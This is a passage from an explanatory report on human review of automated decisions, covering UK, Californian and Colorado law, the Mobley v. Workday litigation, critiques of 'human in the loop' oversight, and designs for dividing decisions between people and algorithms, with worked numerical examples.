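The UK has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, although tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the people affected about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to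 intervene.

The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can set out in regulations what counts as meaningful. People can still ask for human review under British law, but it is now easier to leave humans out of the original decision.

### California and Colorado

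From 1 July 2027, California will prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law's text. If an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, a person has to corroborate it. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. An employer that relies primarily on the output to fire or discipline a worker must tell them so in a written notice, and the worker can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

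The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, which could make the check almost worthless. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because she scanned too few parcels, but her scanner was broken for two days. A manager who compares her score with the scanner's log will find that they match. He would discover the fault only if he talked to her or her supervisor. The law lists witness interviews and supervisors' evaluations as possible evidence, but doesn't require either.

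It also leaves "primarily" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so an employer might claim that the score was only one factor among several. But once someone has shown that a system was used to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives employers a reason to record what reviewers actually did. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek court orders and punitive damages.

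The law doesn't cover hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called the bill's restrictions overly broad and wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked.

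Those rules do cover hiring, along with lending, housing, education and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that let technology replace human decision-making in these areas must tell people beforehand and explain the decision if asked. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, for example when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. As with the GDPR, a business can avoid these duties by involving a person, but the rules set out what that person must do.

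Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law offers human review to people who receive an adverse decision, but only as far as is commercially reasonable.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent US lawsuit over automated hiring depends partly on who made the decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage people because of their race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

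Workday denies this and says employers make the decisions. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said the company's customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

US discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a software company can be an agent if employers hand over to it a job they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She said that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out all applicants over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

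Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that employers would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue them for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable if the vendor weren't liable as an agent.

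The judge dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intended to discriminate. She let Mobley go ahead with the claim that Workday's tools have a discriminatory effect. At that stage, a court assumes that the facts alleged are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Workday's software had rejected Mobley or anyone else.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she held that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants, HR Dive reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal that point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law an agent is directly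 liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability wouldn't depend on whether its customers are liable.

The applicants now want to sue on behalf of everyone the tools screened. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used common screening logic for all its customers, so a court could decide for all the applicants at once whether the tools disadvantage certain groups.

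Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to disband the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the case concerns three features built by two companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that the features assessed most of the people who joined. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) gives a similar account.

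Workday argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is of little use without interview rates. If employers without the feature interviewed 10% of applicants over 40 and employers with it interviewed 5%, the feature might have halved these applicants' chances of an interview, but nearly all of those in both groups would still report rejection or silence.

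According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. The figure favours the applicants, but it also needs care because it may well include people whom a recruiter rejected after reading their CVs.

Better evidence exists, but the applicants may not get it. In May 2026 another judge let Workday withhold data from its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday also says the data the applicants obtained don't include anyone's age, so their expert couldn't analyse age discrimination. Lin will hear both November motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate,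 or that employers actually made the decisions.

There have been few such lawsuits, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use this software, as Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* notes. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two applicants allege that Eightfold, another hiring-software company, compiles reports and scores that fall under consumer-reporting laws, and that applicants should therefore have been able to see them and correct mistakes. Eightfold denies the allegations. If the claim succeeded, applicants could challenge errors in their files without first proving discrimination.

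### The assumption behind these rules

Laws that rely on human review assume that people can do it well. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that this assumption is largely untested and often wrong. People struggle to judge how reliable a particular output is, and telling them to stay alert doesn't solve this. In the experiments with fixed options, people who could overrule a more accurate AI usually made the results worse, which supports Green's argument.

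His second objection is that a reviewer can make a bad system seem acceptable. An agency might hesitate to cut off benefits based on a poor model, but feel able to use the same model if a caseworker signs each decision. When a claimant complains, the agency can point to the caseworker. Green calls this "a loophole" that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability. Wilson and colleagues, who quote this passage, use the word "humanwashing" for claims about a "human in the loop" that make a system look safer without showing what the human achieves.

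Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. Wang and colleagues similarly propose putting the burden of proof on developers and users. Green's process would be slow for minor systems, but it seems reasonable before a government automates decisions about benefits or detention.

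Reviewers can also be blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

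One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when this was hardest to do.

A manager who has to corroborate 60 dismissals in a day could end up in a similar position, because the notice to each worker must say that a human reviewed the decision. California's law penalises the employer, but the company may still dismiss the manager.

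### What makes a review meaningful

Green's argument doesn't show that review is always useless, since the Colorado social workers and a minority of bail judges seem to have used risk scores well.

Another advantage of human review on request over routine checks is that the person asking for it can supply new facts. An official who has approved 200 files that morning may have no reason to look closely at the next one unless the claimant produces new evidence, such as a payslip. But review on request protects only people who know that they can object and have the time and confidence to do it.

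The main legal texts largely agree about what a reviewer needs.

| Text | What it expects of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| EU data-protection authorities' guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision; considers all the relevant data |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support |
| California's privacy rules | Knows how to interpret the output; considers it with other relevant information; has authority to change the decision |
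| California's law on dismissals | Corroborates the output, using the data behind it or other evidence |

None of them sets a minimum time per case or a share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. An organisation could give a trained official full authority, all the relevant files and 90 seconds, and the official might still seem to meet most of these conditions.

How often reviewers reverse the system is some evidence of how much they review, but the rate alone can mislead, even when it looks reasonable. A reviewer who has never reversed anything in 10,000 cases probably isn't reviewing much. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who work with AI about how often they override it, as well as observing them at work.

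Suppose a system makes the wrong recommendation in 50 of 1,000 benefit cases. One official reverses 49 recommendations, of which 30 were wrong and 19 were right. That leaves 39 mistakes, 11 fewer than without review. Another official also reverses 49, but chooses them at random. She corrects two or three mistakes and introduces 46 or 47, leaving about 94. Both officials have the same reversal rate, so if the law treated a high rate as proof of meaningful review, organisations could satisfy it by encouraging random reversals.

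An organisation can learn more by planting files with recommendations it knows are wrong. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If an official catches 32 of 40 planted mistakes, her low reversal rate on real cases probably means that the system is usually right. If she catches four, her approval is little evidence that a recommendation is right, whatever her job title or training. The planted mistakes have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the organisation must also check how many correct recommendations she reverses. It could also vary how long officials have for each file to find out how much time they need.

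Appeals provide another check. If a claimant wins because of new documents, the first reviewer may have done nothing wrong. But when the winning evidence was already in the file, the first reviewer either didn't read it or didn't feel able to act on it.

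## Ways to divide decisions between people and systems

An official who has to approve every file spends most of her time on cases the system has already got right. Organisations can instead have her decide only the cases she handles better than the system, give her opinion before she sees the system's, overrule the system a limited number of times, or supply ratings for a formula to combine.

### Passing on some of the cases

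Under deferral, the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. In an invented example, an agency has 800 clear cases and 200 unclear ones. The model is right in 90% of the clear cases and the official in 85%. In the unclear cases, the model is right 60% of the time and the official 75%.

| Correct decisions | Model alone | Official alone | Model on clear cases, official on unclear ones |
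|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear cases | 720 | 680 | 720 |
| 200 unclear cases | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 840 | 830 | 870 |

The official is less accurate than the model overall, but dividing the cases between them is more accurate than using either alone, and she reads 200 files instead of 1,000.

Passing on the cases the model is least confident about helps only if the official does better on them than the model. If she were right in only 55% of the unclear cases, passing them on would lower the total from 840 to 830. A model may be unsure because nobody could foresee the outcome, in which case the agency pays for her time and gains nothing. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish between rejection learning, which uses only the model's confidence, and learning to defer, which also takes account of how well the person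 is likely to do. Learning to defer fits the model and the rule for passing on cases together, so the model can be tuned to the cases it will keep.

The agency therefore needs records of the official's decisions on both kinds of case, and those records may go out of date. Her 75% accuracy was measured when she saw every file. If she now sees only difficult ones, she may tire or lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like. The division stops helping once her accuracy on unclear cases falls below the model's 60%.

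### Testing whether experts add information

Even when a model is confident, it may be better to give the case to a person, who may know something the model doesn't. Rohan Alur and colleagues devised a test for such knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They look for pairs of cases identical in every fact the model uses, then swap the expert's two decisions in randomly chosen pairs. Suppose a doctor admits one of two such patients and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need hospital care. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would make both wrong. If doctors had no extra information, swaps would reduce errors about as often as they increased them.

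They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have put 80% of the patients in hospital, including 98% of those who needed to be there. The doctors admitted 86% and included 99%, so the score did about as well while admitting fewer patients. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out, possibly whether a patient takes blood thinners.

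In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, so the test shows that the doctors had useful information but not that it improved many decisions. Admission itself may also have affected the result. Patients counted as needing hospital care if they received urgent treatment there, and those sent home could receive it only if they came back. The researchers point out that a different specialist usually decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

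Identical pairs are easy to find when a score uses nine simple facts, but no two X-rays are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that none of a set of models can distinguish. They tested this with eight leading models and three radiologists, who looked for partly or fully collapsed lungs in 500 X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung in 148 of the X-rays, and the radiologists could partly tell which of these patients were healthy. A system that referred X-rays to radiologists only when its models disagreed would not have referred any of these 148.

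That alone doesn't justify passing these patients to a radiologist. The published rates imply that 106 of them had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. That radiologist was therefore right 107 times, while the models were right 106 times, but nearly half of the patients the radiologist cleared were ill. Following the radiologist makes sense only if a false alarm is about as bad as a missed collapse, or worse. The correct answer was also the majority opinion of five other radiologists, who may share some habits with those tested. The radiologists tested saw only the X-ray, so a doctor who had examined the patient might add more.

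### Judging separately

People who see an algorithm's prediction first may follow it too readily or dismiss it too quickly. An organisation can avoid both by having people make their own predictions without seeing the algorithm's, then combining the two by a fixed rule. In 1990 the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch recommended giving the model's and the manager's sales forecasts equal weight. In their data, the combined forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

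Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If a model and a manager each have a typical error of 30 units and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 21. If the manager's typical error is 60, the average has an error of about 34, and the company would do better using the model alone. With unrelated errors, an equally weighted average beats the model as long as the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's. That limit is lower if both make the same mistakes. In the Kickstarter tournament, averaging did worse than the best model alone.

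Yes-or-no judgements cannot be averaged, so *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The final answer always has at least one person's support, although the AI and the second person can outvote the first.

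They compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The difference arose in the third of cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did better, rejecting its answer 80% of the time compared with 47% for tie-breakers. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, and it could easily do worse with an AI that was often wrong.

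The tree also fails when people are poor at the task. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time. If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is right only 79.2% of the time, and the organisation would do much better to use the AI alone. The tree beats an AI that is right 90% of the time only if people are right more than 75% of the time. In the hotel-review data, where people alone were right just 51% of the time, the tree did worse than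 some versions of advice that came with an explanation.

In practice the errors aren't independent. The tie-breakers agreed with the AI's wrong answers more than half the time, presumably because a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too. The comparison also favours the tree because it can call on a second person and the usual arrangement can't. At the average rates, 1,000 cases would need about 330 extra opinions and produce about 45 more correct decisions, or one for roughly every seven opinions. That may be worthwhile in cancer screening but not for card payments. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best people as tie-breakers. In their data, weak performers paired with strong tie-breakers were about 17 points more accurate than they were with AI advice.

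### A limited number of overrides

A cap on overrides, which the hiring study's results supported, could help if people used them on the cases they were surest about.

The manager in the earlier example spots ten real "broken legs" in 1,000 cases and imagines another 90, while the formula is right in 70% of ordinary cases. Without a cap, her overrides reduce the number of correct decisions by 26. If she may make only 20 overrides and can tell which of her reasons are strongest, she uses them on the ten real cases and ten imagined ones, and gains six correct decisions. If she can't tell, her 20 will include about two real cases, and she loses about five correct decisions. Both results are better than with no cap, but her overrides improve on the formula alone only if she can rank her reasons.

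A manager with a limited supply also has to decide when to use it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker with K overrides to spend over T periods. In each period she has one place to give to one of two households. The standing rule gives it to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the one that would benefit more. She should override when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later:

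threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of periods left, including the present one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the most benefit she can expect given τ and k.

Suppose a person has one override left, and using it would gain nothing in half of all weeks, 2 units in a quarter of them and 10 in the other quarter, an average of 3. In the last week, she should use it for any gain at all. With two weeks left, she should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2, because waiting until the last week gains 3 on average. With three weeks left, waiting gains 4.75 on average.

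When a decision-maker can override a system only a limited number of times, how she should use her overrides depends on the relative sizes of the gains across cases, so multiplying every gain by 100 would not change how often she overrides. She should save her overrides if a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest, but she can use them steadily from the start if the gains are similar. Two organisations with the same cap on overrides may therefore both be right to use them quite differently.

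In the model, the decision-maker knows exactly how much each override would gain. In practice, people often overestimate the value of their exceptions. The model therefore shows how to ration overrides that are already good, but it can't show whether a cap would lead people to choose good ones.

Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. They followed no formula, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to the caseworkers' usual choices and counted decisions that differed from the tree's as overrides. When the tree would have placed a household in transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send it to a shelter instead if more people had recently left transitional housing. A typical rise in the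 number of people leaving was associated with 19% lower odds of this override. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, perhaps because difficult cases had waited over the weekend.

As would be expected, caseworkers used housing when it was available. They had no cap on overrides, and the analysis doesn't show whether the households they made exceptions for did better. An organisation that wants a cap would have to test one itself. It would also need a way to grant extra overrides, because otherwise a family in an emergency could be refused help only because the month's overrides had run out.

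### Ratings for a formula to combine

People can also contribute before the formula runs. An employer might define four traits, describe what a 1, a 3 and a 5 look like for each, and have interviewers rate every candidate on all four before anyone sees a total. The interviewers do what Dawes thought people did well, which is to notice and code what matters, and a formula then combines the ratings. This works best when the organisation knows in advance which traits matter, because a decisive fact that fits none of the four has no effect on the total.

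The main evidence for this arrangement is the long record of formulas outperforming experts. Some of those formulas included human ratings. But careful questioning doesn't guarantee a good score. Liu and colleagues describe the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many US cities adopted to decide which homeless people should get housing first. A caseworker spends about an hour asking a client about sensitive parts of their life, and the answers produce a score. Evaluations found that the score could understate some people's vulnerability, and the organisation that developed the questionnaire announced that cities should phase it out.

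People who lose the power to decide may adjust their ratings to get the result they want. Liu and colleagues cite research in which child welfare caseworkers did this. Hiding the formula's weights makes such adjustment harder, but it also makes the decision harder to explain. An organisation can check for it by looking for a cluster of totals just above the cut-off, or by having a second person rate a random sample of cases.

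The formula can also include a person's overall opinion and learn how much weight it deserves. Alur and colleagues do this separately for each group of cases that the models can't tell apart. Take the fraud analyst again. Among payments scoring 0.07, 15% of those she suspected were fraudulent, compared with 5% of the rest, so the fitted rule for these payments would be

chance of fraud = 0.05 + 0.10 × S

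where S is 1 if she is suspicious and 0 if she isn't. In a group where her suspicions had no relation to fraud, the weight on S would be zero and the bank could stop asking her. She doesn't have to know when to trust herself, because the records settle that. But the bank needs many past opinions in each group, and the weights will be wrong if her skill changes or if she starts exaggerating to get payments blocked.

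### Matching the design to the decision

Liu and colleagues sort these arrangements by who has which information and whether a person must make the final decision.

| | A person need not decide | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Person and model have similar information | Automate | Help the person to accept the model's advice |
| Person may have different information | Divide the cases between them | Show the person where each of them tends to do better |

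The bank's fraud model belongs mostly in the top left, because an analyst usually has little information beyond the model's inputs. Child protection belongs in the bottom right, because the law requires a person to decide and the social workers have read the new allegation.

The top-right box is the most difficult case. Liu and colleagues suggest simple models that people can understand, information about accuracy, and practice on cases with known answers. These should make people more willing to take good advice. But if the ideal reviewer nearly always accepts the model's answer, she contributes little beyond formal approval. An organisation that needs her for accountability should make sure she can still recognise and stop a bad recommendation.

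A person who has the same information as a model may still have something to add. The radiologists saw only the X-rays that were given to the models, yet they noticed things the models had missed. An organisation should therefore use a test like Alur's before it decides which row it is in. The scheme is a starting point and doesn't cover every design. Independent aggregation, for example, can work in either row if people and the model make different mistakes.

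### Introducing a system in stages

An organisation can begin with a silent trial, in which the system scores real cases but nobody sees the scores. This tests whether a model that worked elsewhere also works on local cases. Liu and colleagues recount that when researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on outside data, it gave alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. A hospital could discover this in a silent trial before any nurse had to respond to an alert. The trial also records what staff decide without the system's help, which the hospital needs for a deferral rule or a test of expertise.

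To find out what people will do with the scores, which a silent trial can't show, the organisation needs a randomised comparison in which some staff have the system and others don't. In one large pilot, caseworkers randomly given a tool that recommended employment programmes largely ignored it. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the predictions together, so a university that bought only the software shouldn't expect the same gain.

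Assigning the system to people instead of cases has another advantage. Liu and colleagues note that people may ignore a score they see only occasionally, which may be one reason the score had so little effect in the bail trial.

A system that succeeds in a trial may fail when it is expanded. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial because its few staff couldn't respond to everyone in time. Adding one office or team at a time, with a comparison group at each step, is safer.

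Once the system is in use, the organisation can use a log of overrides and the reasons for them to improve the model as well as to check the staff. If doctors often depart from the bleeding score because a patient takes blood thinners, the hospital should record blood thinner use for every patient and test whether adding it improves the score. Some of the information that only the doctors had is then available in every case, including those where a tired doctor would have missed it.

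Before launch, the organisation should agree on what would make it suspend the system. For example, a benefits office might find in its silent trial that 4% of the system's decisions are wrong. After launch, it could check 200 random decisions every month and suspend the system if 16 or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 4%, the office will suspend the system by chance in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate has risen to 10%, the office has about an 86% chance of suspending the system in the first month. A single very serious mistake, such as stopping the benefits of someone in intensive care, might also justify a pause.

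The power to stop the system should belong to someone whose career doesn't depend on the project. The office also has to keep enough people who can decide cases without the system, or it will keep using the system even when it's faulty because claimants would otherwise go unpaid.
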